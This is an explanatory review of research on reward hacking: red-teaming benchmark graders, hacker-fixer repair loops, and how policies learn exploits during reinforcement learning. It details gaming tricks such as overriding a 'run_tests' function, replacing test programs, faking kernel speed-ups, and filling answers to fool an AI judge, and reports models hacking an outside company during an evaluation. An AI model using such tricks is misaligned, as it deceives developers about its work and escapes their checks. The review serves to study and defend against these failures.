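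If these tasks resemble a random sample of similar ones, the 3/n rule puts this attacker's success rate below about 5%. That limit applies only if the attacker works under the same restrictions. In a separate experiment, Rajan let an attacker read the tests, and it beat one of 67 tasks. That task was to recover a text stored in simulated DNA. The attacker generated the text itself, which was possible because the grader always used the same random seed. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed this flaw.

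Rajan also tested the graders by damaging the reference results for 40 tasks in known ways. A program added noise, shuffled rows, multiplied values or replaced them with invalid entries, and each task's grader then scored the damaged versions. Five graders gave full marks to results that were clearly wrong. One of them was supposed to check where a function reached its lowest value, but it checked only the value and the number of rows, so it accepted a table in which every location was invalid.

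The one-attempt attacks had failed against all five of these graders, and the red team had scored zero on the four it finished. The damaged results test for a different weakness. They started from a correct answer, which the red team didn't have, while the red team had to find a way to pass without doing the science. Its failure to find one is decent evidence that these tasks have no easy shortcut, but not that a passing result is right. A policy that learns to do most of the work could still settle on a wrong answer that a loose grader accepts. Rajan repaired four of the five graders. The fifth accepts a map whose values are 34% too high, and a specialist will have to decide how much error to allow the method.

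## Repeated rounds of attack and repair on graders

After a repair like Rajan's, an attacker can look for another exploit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) checked how common exploits are by telling three AI models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. In these tasks, a model works at a computer's command line, for example to configure a server, and a program grades the result. The attacking models couldn't read the grader's code but still found exploits for 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

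According to *every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the benchmark's creators also had an AI agent try to cheat on all of them. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, still found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Agents scored up to 12 percentage points higher on the paper's corrected version, so the original had also been marking some good work as failed.

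The count of 409 exploitable tasks is uncertain. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reports the same 3,632 successful attacks but only 323 exploitable tasks, 13 of them in Terminal Bench 2.0. The difference comes entirely from the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks, which share some tasks, so the two papers probably counted duplicates differently.

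Many tasks had several exploits. One task was to set up a virtual display that supported three screen resolutions. Attackers passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process with the right name, and by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected lines. If the grader's owner blocks the script, the empty packages may still work.

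### The first version of the loop

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a method that automates the search for the next exploit. A "hacker" model tries to pass the grader without doing the task. A "fixer" changes the grader to block the exploit, and a "solver" then attempts the task honestly. If the solver passes, the change stays and the hacker attacks the new grader. In May, Wang and colleagues had described a similar loop that reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks.

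Zhong and colleagues ran their loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired graders with stronger models. On KernelBench, models write programs for graphics chips and are scored on the speed-up over a reference program. There, the attacks' success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. But these attackers couldn't adapt the way a policy in training can. Each model wrote its attacks once, without seeing the grader or any score, and the researchers ran the same attacks against every version of the grader.

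The KernelBench graders also became too strict. To save computing time, the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution never used the standard function for loading custom graphics code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that function. By the fifth round, the grader stopped every attack that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written without hints, but it also rejected every honest solution. Relaxing the fixer's extra restrictions let 98% of Gemini's honest solutions pass again, but it also let through 61% of the attacks. The same change worked much better on the graders from round eight onwards, which still blocked every attack.

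Using a real solver helped on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, but honest solving still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, while the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39.2% to 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the loop preserved honest performance, which is hard to reconcile with an 11-point fall that is unlikely to be chance. In one task, a model had to debug a program for logistic regression, a common statistical method. The fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This blocked programs that only appeared to be finished, but it also rejected legitimate ones that used a slightly different formula.

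### Isolating the grader and checking repairs

Zeng and colleagues' version, from October 2026, starts by separating the grader from the model's work. On many benchmarks, the tests run on the machine the model has just been using, which is why BenchJack's settings file could mark every test as passed. The new method first runs the reference solution on a throwaway copy of that machine and records which files the solution changes. To grade a model's work, it copies only those files from the model's machine to a fresh one. If the model has replaced the testing program on its own machine, the replacement isn't copied.

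The hacker then gets to read the grader's code and the list of files, though it can't change either. This makes up for some of its weakness. In the June experiments, a hacker that could read a KernelBench grader saw that the score was the reference program's running time divided by that of the hacker's own program. It found the reference program in memory and made it do pointless calculations, so the grader reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code used this trick.

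After a successful attack, the fixer can change the grader, the model's machine or the list of files. Zeng and colleagues accept the repair only if it passes three checks:

- An AI reviewer finds that the repair hasn't changed what the task requires.
- Every honest solution in a stored collection still passes.
- A model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader can still solve the task.

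The last check caught a mistake in the repair of a task to write an image-classifying program. The fixer had shortened the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed, but a new honest solution failed because it needed one of the removed files. The fixer put that file back on the list and kept the rest of the repair.

The loop runs for up to 15 rounds, and a task to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, shows why it might need that many. At first the whole project folder went to the grading machine, including any tests the model had rewritten. The fixer limited the transfer to one file and added its own tests. The hacker then disabled the library function that those tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. After the fixer built the comparison into the tests, the hacker tried inventing answers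 for the test cases, skipping tests and ending the run early, and the fixer had to block these too.

### Tests with stronger attackers

Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on Terminal Bench with GPT-5.6-Luna and tested the result with three stronger models. The table gives the results for one of these, Claude Opus 5, as shares of attempts. The model made three attempts at each of 102 tasks in each condition. Known exploits are eight published tricks that the researchers described to the attacker.

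| Grader | Attack without hints | Attack with known exploits | Attack after reading the grader | Honest solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Isolated, one repair, checked | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Isolated, one repair, unchecked | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Isolated, up to 15 rounds, checked | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
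| Isolated, up to 15 rounds, unchecked | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Not isolated, up to 15 rounds, checked | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

The full method reduced Opus 5's success without hints from 69.9% to 12.1%, while honest solving fell by only about two points, which could be chance. This is good evidence that a weaker tester can help protect a grader against a stronger attacker, but the tester needed to read the grader during the loop. When Luna couldn't do so, Opus 5 later succeeded in 91.2% of the attempts in which it could read the grader.

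Even with the full method, that figure was 63.1%, and Opus 5 beat 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The other two attackers, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 49.3% and 40.2% of attempts when they could read the repaired graders. A developer who tested only with published exploits would have seen success fall from 95.4% to 5.2% and might have thought the work was nearly finished. Once the grader was isolated, Opus 5 did worse with the published exploits as hints than with no hints, probably because they directed it to tricks that no longer worked.

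The difference was even larger on KernelBench. After GPT-5.6-Terra repaired the graders for 53 tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the grader and in none when it could not. The June result of 0% for its predecessor is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who knows how the grader works would succeed.

### One repair or fifteen rounds

For the single repair, Zeng and colleagues let the hacker attack the isolated grader up to 45 times and collect up to 15 successful attacks. The fixer then saw all of them and made one repair. With the same checks on honest solutions, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of its attempts when it could read the grader, 20 percentage points more than after the repeated rounds. In their discussion, Zeng and colleagues instead compare the repeated rounds with the single repair without those checks, where the rate was 72.5%, and so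 understate the advantage of the repeated rounds.

On the Astropy task, the single repair kept the library's comparison function because no attack had given the fixer a reason to replace it. Opus 5 beat that grader in all three attempts but never beat the grader from the loop. But the loop cost about six times as much as the single repair, roughly $153 for 105 tasks compared with $25. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may explain some of the difference in results.

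Dropping the checks made the graders harder to cheat but worse at recognising honest work. With the single repair, successful attacks by an Opus 5 that could read the grader fell by another 11 points, and honest solving fell by the same amount. Over repeated rounds, attacks fell by less than six points while honest solving fell by 20, with most of that loss by the second round. Rajan had found a similar problem with AI-written repair tests, most of which rejected the reference solution.

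No single check accounts for the whole benefit. Without the stored solutions, honest solving ended at 87.6%, and removing either of the other checks did not clearly change it. When one check is missing, the others seem to partly compensate.

### When the hacker gives up

The loop can stop before the fifteenth round if the hacker fails three attempts in a row. It then labels the task "robust", provided that the fixer has made at least one repair and no earlier attack has earned full marks from the current version. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, three failures rule out only success rates above about 63%, even if the attempts are independent. A hacker that succeeds 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

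One KernelBench task got this label and then failed a test by a stronger attacker, Opus 5. The task was to speed up a program that averages large sets of numbers. The hacker tried a series of attacks, and the fixer blocked each one. The hacker first overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros. In later attacks it read the saved answers, altered the reference program, and returned correct results while the grader was checking them but zeros while it was measuring speed. It then computed the correct result once and reused it. After the fixer blocked that too, the hacker's next three attempts failed. Opus 5 then got an inflated speed-up by moving the calculation to the computer's main processor, where the grader wasn't measuring time.

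The success rates also depend on an AI judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, which classifies answers with full marks as cheats or honest solutions. In the audit of 1,860 tasks, the researchers checked the first 49 tasks where an AI judge had confirmed an exploit and found no false alarms. That check couldn't reveal exploits that the judge had mistaken for honest work. Such mistakes may be more common after the repairs, because the crude exploits no longer work and the remaining ones may look more like real solutions. If so, the repairs helped less than one would conclude from the success rates.

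No judge checked for cheating when honest solving was measured, so any answer with full marks counted. A model that cheated without being asked would have raised the honest-solving figure, and blocking its exploit would have seemed to harm honest work. This probably matters little, since Zhong and colleagues' judge flagged only five such answers in a similar test, and on inspection four were borderline and one was a false alarm.

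A bigger limitation is that the tasks were limited to 102 that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the rates don't apply to Terminal Bench as a whole. The method also needs tasks that a model can solve, because it accepts a repair only after a model has solved the task honestly. If a task is too hard for Luna, Luna can't be used to check that the repaired grader still accepts good work. Developers who want to prepare graders for future models will often need them for tasks this hard.

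The results were also weaker on 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection that an automated system generated for training. Opus 5's attacks without hints still succeeded in 35.1% of attempts, down from 90.1%, and its honest solving fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solving fell by eight percentage points.

### The old case against "penetrate and patch"

Security engineers have long argued about whether repeated attack and repair can make a system secure. The 1974 Air Force report on Multics, which Karger and Schell reprinted with their later commentary, called insecurity a fundamental weakness that "patches" and "add-ons" could not correct. It recommended rebuilding systems around a small, verifiably correct core. McGraw's *Software Security* criticizes the repair approach, known as "penetrate and patch", as reactive because it mainly addresses known problems.

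Marcus Ranum, a security executive, added that if the approach worked, testers should be running out of bugs. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) replied that they would run out if developers stopped writing new software. It argued that if the industry had ten years to repair the same old versions of Windows and other systems, it would eliminate all their vulnerabilities.

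A grader comes closer to meeting this condition than an operating system does, because its task stays the same and nobody needs to add features. But exploits remained after 15 rounds. When Opus 5 could read the grader, Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five. Repairs also add code that an attacker can use. The hacker in the Astropy task overwrote a function that the fixer had written to stop the previous attack, much as the Air Force team got back into Multics through a hole that Honeywell's corrections had created.

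The experiments also support the argument for better design. Isolation alone reduced the success rate with known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%, while 15 rounds of repair without isolation left it at 82.0%. But isolation alone achieved almost nothing against an attacker who could read the grader, and most of the improvement came from the repairs that followed. Some graders need a different design before any repair can help. One Terminal Bench task requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. The result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the test environment, so no change to the grader's code would let it detect the difference.

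Like McGraw, Zhong and colleagues dislike reactive repair. They complain that benchmark maintainers usually wait for someone to cheat, then remove that entry and patch that grader. They would instead look for exploits before anyone relies on the scores and attack again after every repair. Zeng and colleagues add the checks on honest solutions and suggest continuing the loop as policies improve, which is affordable at about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task. These steps address much of the complaint about reactive repair, but they don't overcome Karger and Schell's objection that a team's failure to find a flaw shows only that this team didn't find one. Zeng and colleagues accept this and state that the "robust" label doesn't guarantee security.

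Zhong and colleagues argue that a limited hacker may be enough. If the hacker and the policy are versions of the same model, they will tend to find the same exploits, so the hacker is unlikely to miss one that the policy would find. Similarity among testers is a weakness when the real attacker is a stranger, but it could be useful here. The argument is plausible at the start of training, but the policy changes with every update, so developers would have to keep updating the hacker too.

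## What happens when a tested grader is used in training

Zhong and colleagues expected a hacker and a policy built from the same model to find the same exploits. Training runs only partly support this. Some policies have learned exploits they almost never used before training. Others have trained for hundreds of steps against tests with known holes without exploiting those holes more often.

### From one answer in a thousand to most of them

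In one coding setup, a grader checks solutions to LeetCode programming problems by calling a function named "run_tests". The instructions mention this name, and a model can include its own version of the function, which then replaces the grader's. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After 200 steps, averaged over three runs, it exploited the loophole on about 79% of new problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the function. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked.

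A tester who sampled 300 ordinary answers from the untrained model would have had about a three in four chance of seeing no attempts. But each training step produced 256 answers, so 100 steps would have included about 23 attempts even if the rate had stayed at 0.09%. A tester who told the model to cheat would have had a much better chance of finding the loophole.

Prime Intellect, a company that sells AI training services, describes a cheaper experiment in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and received extra reward for using a particular word that the instructions didn't mention.

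| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Training can't reinforce an exploit that never appears, and a rare enough exploit may never appear, so Prime Intellect goes too far in concluding that rarity delays an exploit but never prevents it. With 128 stories per step, a run produced only about 12,800 stories, and a word that the model used once in a million stories would most likely never have appeared. The true rate of "Tuesday" is also very uncertain, because the percentages all fit a sample of 640 stories, and the word probably appeared in just one of them.

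Even if developers measure a model's starting rate of hacking well, they can't tell from it when hacking will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on LeetCode tasks, with two sizes of Qwen3 model and two kinds of loophole, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the number of attempts at each task and the size of each training update. More attempts could make hacking take over sooner, presumably because a rare hack was more likely to turn up and earn a reward.

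The researchers also built a simulator that tracks, for each task, the probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, then adjusts them for all tasks using effects learned from real runs. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the typical takeover step for eight new setups with the larger model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they used five real runs of each setup to predict five others.

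This is good evidence that developers can forecast hacking, but only for exploits they can already detect. A developer who doesn't know about a loophole can't tell the simulator which answers are hacks.

### Looking for hacks before they are common

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate exploit rates that were too low to measure by ordinary sampling. It trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to imitate solutions that exploited flawed graders, and saved copies of the model along the way. The researchers then gave each copy the opening words of another model's reasoning about how to cheat and let it continue. The estimated exploit rate from $m$ attempts was

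$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i \, \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ended in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The fraction corrects for the borrowed opening $y_i$. It divides the probability $p$ that the model under study would have written that opening by the probability $q$ that the other model would.

For the first saved copy, the estimate was about 3 in a billion. Ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000, although the researchers saw only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts. The estimates stayed at least hundreds of times too low until the true rate passed 1%, and late in training they exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

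The method failed early on because it looked for deliberate cheating, while most early exploits seemed accidental. In one early copy, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The trend in the estimates did better, correctly predicting which of 16 combinations of model and exploit type would pass a 10% exploit rate. But EleutherAI acknowledges that this mostly meant distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not. The training also used imitation, so the method still needs to be tested on reinforcement learning.

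Sometimes a developer learns of a flaw in a grader because the policy exploits it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks from Meta in which a model uses simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. The grader compares the model's actions with a reference solution and uses an AI judge to check whether differently worded messages mean the same thing. When the researchers used an early version of this grader for reinforcement learning, the policy began filling its answers with increasingly complicated code. When asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events, it sent convoluted template commands that named nobody, and the judge accepted the answer.

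The researchers added a check on the style of answers, which stopped this exploit and any further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments. They also report that the grader agreed with people on 98% of 450 hand-labelled attempts. Those attempts came from models doing the tasks, so they are unlikely to include the strange answers that a policy develops when it is trained against the grader. The researchers also altered correct solutions in known ways to see whether the grader noticed, but they warn that such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated. They don't describe how they tested the early version of the grader, so the case shows that training can expose a flaw, but not that a particular test had missed it.

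### Training on tests with known holes

Rajan, whose audits showed that coding tests often accept wrong programs, called a training comparison the natural next step. Zhang made that comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) and registered the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. The training used either those original tests or a newer set with about 105 tests per problem. Zhang did five 400-step runs with each set of tests, keeping the tasks and settings the same.

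The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward, but this was mostly due to how reward was counted. On 292 problems kept out of training, the policies trained on the newer, better tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the gap was probably no larger than 0.75 points. That is within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set beforehand for calling the harm small. Zhang scored both groups with the newer kind of test, which if anything should have favoured the policies trained on it.

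The result is less reassuring than it looks, because neither group learned much from training. Scores on the new problems rose by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of the gain. The loss could have been larger in a longer or more productive run.

The test made before training predicted where wrong rewards would occur. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many were suspect, meaning that they passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. This count correlated at 0.80 with each task's share of suspect rewards during training. On tasks flagged this way, 45.9% of the rewarded answers failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. A review of all 2,821 suspect answers confirmed that about 48% were wrong, while others failed because of faults in the newer tests.

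But the policy didn't use the holes more as training went on. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and the weak tests didn't catch them. Two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, showed no increase either, even in separate runs of 800 steps. The evidence for Llama is weak, because with three runs the study would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

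### Why some flaws take over

Experiments with planted errors help explain the difference. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with long decimal numbers, using graders with deliberate faults. Random mistakes mostly slowed training. But when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models started using the word and their arithmetic stopped improving too soon. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote what looked like a Python program followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

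The two words did different amounts of damage because they brought different habits with them. For each phrase $t$, the researchers measured

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the phrase and $A^*(y)$ is how much better than average answer $y$ is according to a correct grader. A common phrase with a negative $C$ led to collapse, because the grader was rewarding a habit that went with wrong answers. A common phrase with a positive $C$ usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative $C$ tended to disappear, because the model was learning to give correct answers and those answers seldom contained them. This is evidence against Prime Intellect's view that rarity only causes a delay.

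A lower error rate in the grader didn't guarantee better training. One grader accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct number, and training levelled off early. A version that allowed errors in only one direction accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, apparently because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

The holes in Zhang's tests were common from the start, but each was specific to one problem. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one problem won't pass the tests for the next, so the model couldn't learn one trick that worked everywhere. Wrong programs also earned no more reward than correct ones, so when a problem's attempts included both, training didn't favor the wrong ones. Replacing "run_tests" was extremely rare, but it worked on every problem, including those where the model couldn't score any other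 way.

How easily hacking transfers between problems may also explain why getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. Its roughly 750 coding problems contained 26 kinds of exploit, and the researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. But Qwen3-4B learned the LeetCode loophole, which required only one trick.

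Training length matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang's runs were four to eight times as long as Qwen3-4B needed to discover the LeetCode loophole. A developer who finds a hole should therefore ask how often the untrained model already uses it, whether the same trick works across many tasks, and how many answers the run will produce. Zhang's result suggests that scattered holes in short tests do little harm to small models over a few hundred steps, but it doesn't justify leaving a general exploit in place just because models rarely use it.

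### Letting the policy find exploits in a trial run

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to search for exploits before the real training run. In one proposal, they start a trial run in which the model is told to look for unintended exploits, use them, and write "CHEAT" with an explanation each time. Training rewards successful exploits as usual, but the developers can search the answers for the label. They check which exploits are real and repair the task. When the trial turns up no more exploits, they restart training with normal instructions. They can also give the model extra reward for reporting real exploits and a small penalty for false alarms.

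There is very little evidence for the method. The researcher who proposed it had barely tested it and reported only that it worked in one environment. The audit by Zeng and colleagues gives some indirect support, because models told to cheat found many exploits even without further training.

However, permission to cheat may not always speed up the search for exploits. Prime Intellect told models that they could optimise for any scoring pattern. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, use of a planted exploit rose sharply at step 51 with this permission and at step 64 without it. In a 3-billion-parameter version, it didn't rise sharply within 100 steps with permission, but did at step 66 without it. These comparisons are weak evidence either way, because the prompt was milder than an order to find exploits and each result seems to come from a single run.

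The method also depends on the model recognizing that it is cheating. A model might well label a plan to replace "run_tests" as cheating. It would be unlikely to label the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, which looked like honest attempts, or the accidental exploits that EleutherAI saw early in training. If flattery earns a high score and the model already tends to flatter people, it may not label the flattery either. A trial run therefore seems best suited to finding deliberate tricks, and developers would still need another way to find ordinary wrong answers that pass.

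### Choosing which answers to check

During training, developers can check some of the rewarded answers with a better grader that is too expensive to use on all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with the LeetCode loophole in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (October 2026). They started from a copy of Qwen3-4B that was already hacking in 24.2% of its answers, trained it for 40 more steps, and planned to check about a third of the passing answers against each problem's real tests. They penalized every hack they caught. They tried three methods of choosing which answers to check, with three runs of each.

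| Passing answers checked | Share of hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Single answers at random | 45.6–55.8% |
| All those for randomly chosen problems | 36.3–51.7% |
| All those for the problems with the fewest passes | Near zero |

The successful method also needed only about half as many checks, because it got rid of the hacks and so left fewer passing answers to check. It works because this kind of training compares each answer with the other attempts at the same problem. If $k$ of $K$ attempts pass and the rest fail, the training signal for each pass is

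$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

With 16 attempts, a hack that is the only pass gets a training signal of 3.75, while a hack that is one of 12 passes gets 0.56. Catching a hack that is the only pass therefore does much more to stop the policy from learning to hack.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of answers. A normal pass earned 3.5 points and a failure 0.5. Suppose four of the 16 attempts at a problem pass by hacking and the other 12 fail. The average score is 1.25, so each hack scores 2.25 above it. If the developer catches all four hacks and gives them 0.5, all 16 scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If each hack gets −2.5 instead, it scores 2.25 below the new average of −0.25, and training discourages hacking as strongly as it had encouraged it before.

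Li and colleagues checked the eight problems with the fewest passes at each step. When they scored caught hacks as ordinary failures, 46.4% of answers were still hacks, no better than when they checked eight random problems. When they gave caught hacks the penalty of −2.5 instead, hacking fell to 0.04%. Earlier experiments on the same loophole had found a similar but smaller difference with a perfect detector. Discarding every hack still let the hacking rate rise to 0.9%, while penalising hacks kept it near zero.

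Even with the better method, checking only a tenth of the passing answers left hacking above 40% in both runs, while checking a fifth stopped it. To predict whether a plan would work, the researchers added up the training signals that hacks would receive at the start, after any penalties. A positive total meant that training would encourage hacking overall. The sign of the total correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded a prediction in advance.

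A second environment, in which Qwen2.5-3B wrote arithmetic expressions to reach a target number, gave a similar result. Hacking ended at 0.08% when the researchers first checked the problems with the fewest passes, and at 50.1% in the one run where they chose problems at random. This is strong evidence that the choice of checks matters once hacking is visible. But the runs were short and began after the exploit had emerged, so they can't show how many checks would stop a policy from discovering it. The researchers also assumed that the better grader was reliable. If it misses some exploits, the penalties could steer the policy towards those.

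Egashira and colleagues tried something simpler, using a correct grader for some entire training steps. Doing this once every ten steps undid most of the harm from errors that had caused a plateau. With the "python" error, training still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the correct grader every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

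### Misbehaviour beyond the training task

A learned exploit can carry over to problems outside the training set. In the LeetCode runs where Li and colleagues checked randomly chosen problems, the policies hacked in 49% to 62% of their answers to new problems, up from 14.9% at the start. When the researchers checked the problems with the fewest passes first, the rate was at most 0.3%.

Reward hacking is a greater risk if a model that learns to cheat on code also starts to misbehave in other ways. Zhang cites a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that this can happen. Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic work from August 2026 for the possibility that hacking in training leads to harmful actions once people are using the model. If so, developers can't judge the harm from a flawed grader by coding scores alone.

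Anthropic's 2025 study also found that changing the training instructions to present hacking as acceptable could reduce the wider misbehaviour. In the LeetCode setup, similar instructions did not reliably prevent the hacking itself, and some runs still learned the exploit almost completely. These findings are compatible because the instructions may change what a model learns from cheating without stopping it from cheating.

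The wider effect may also depend on the kind of flaw. Zhang notes that cheating seems to drive the effect, and that no cheating is involved when a wrong program happens to pass weak tests, although the experiment didn't test for wider misbehaviour. Repairing the grader may not undo everything a policy has learned. Zhang cites another experiment in which training with a correct reward cut hacking to 3% but left the model just as able to exploit the flawed reward. A developer who discovers an exploit during a run may therefore do better to restart from a copy saved before the hacking began.

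## Where testing a grader differs from testing a network

A thief who attacks the retailer's shop is a stranger, so the retailer can only guess what the thief knows and how long they will keep trying. By contrast, the policy that attacks a grader is the developer's own software, and the developer decides how many attempts it gets. Most of the differences in the table follow from this.

| | Retailer's shop | Grader used in training |
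|---|---|---|
| Real attacker | A criminal who picks the target | The policy, which changes with every update |
| Number of attempts | Limited by patience and the risk of arrest | Often millions |
| What testers may do | Whatever the contract, the law and safety allow | Almost anything, on a copy |
| What testers can see | Whatever the client shares | Usually all the code, or the reward model's weights |
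| Proof of success | Access to something forbidden | A high score, plus evidence that the work is wrong |
| What a repair can break | Service to customers | Recognition of correct work |
| Who gains from a false pass | The client, at least until a break-in | Mainly whoever sells the grader |

A successful attack is harder to recognize on a grader than on a network. A penetration tester who can read another customer's order in an online shop has clearly broken in, but a program that gets full marks from a grader may be correct. Bad repairs to a grader are also harder to notice. Customers complain within hours if a security fix breaks the shop's payment page, but nobody complains if a repaired grader starts rejecting correct programs, and training then makes the policy less likely to write them.

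The retailer may want the certificate more than it wants to know whether its network is secure, but an AI developer that trusts a bad grader wastes its own money. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that build training tasks for them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and one estimate puts the computing used to train on each task at about $2,400. Zeng and colleagues' repair loop cost about $1.45 per task, so a developer has little financial reason to skip such a test. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key measure of quality. But a startup with a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars per quarter benefits when its tasks pass inspection, and it may sell the same flawed task to several developers.

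### An exploit that appears once in 100,000 attempts

Suppose an untrained policy stumbles on an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, and a tester samples 10,000 ordinary attempts. The chance that the tester never sees the exploit is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%$$

In a training run of 5 million attempts, the same exploit would turn up about 50 times, even if training never made it more common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of about this size, with 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. At 512 answers per step, the exploit would first appear after about 200 steps on average.

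Training then reinforces the exploit. DeepSeek's method compared each answer with 15 others to the same question, so an exploit that was the only answer to pass would get an especially strong training signal, as in Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs. The update makes the exploit slightly more likely, so it will probably recur sooner and appear more than 50 times in the run.

By the 3/n rule, 10,000 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. The tester would need 15 million failures to lower that limit to one expected success in a run of 5 million attempts, three times the length of the run itself. Ordinary sampling is therefore an impractical way to show that a grader is safe to use in a long run. Testers have to make exploits more likely than in training, for instance by telling a model to cheat or letting it read the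 grader's code.

The calculation also assumes that the exploit works on every task. DeepSeek's run went through its questions about 1.6 times, so each question got about 26 attempts. An exploit that worked on only one question, with a one in 100,000 chance per attempt, would have only about a one in 4,000 chance of appearing during the whole run. Among rare exploits, testers should therefore worry most about those that work on many tasks.

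Developers can also limit how long the policy attacks a weak grader, whereas a shop can limit login attempts but can't decide when criminals will stop trying. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found they were prone to reward hacking in large runs. In the last training stage of a later model, it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

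Some common quality checks could favor exploitable tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to pass a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since a task that no model passes may be impossible. But an impossible task with an exploit could meet that requirement through cheating alone. To rule this out, someone has to read the passing attempts or solve the task without seeing the answer.

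### What makes the grader's tester's job easier

A developer can copy a grader and let testers crash it, delete its files or attack it for hours. No hosting company has to consent, and no customer loses service. If an attack destroys the copy, testers can start another from the same state, which also lets them repeat an attack exactly. The teams that GAO described could not treat a working weapon system this way.

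Some safety limits still apply, because the attacker may be hard to contain. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) cites reports of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. A developer who tells a capable model to cheat therefore needs to isolate it well from other people's systems.

People testing a grader can also usually read all the code, and they often have a reference solution, while penetration testers rarely have anything like one for a company's own software.

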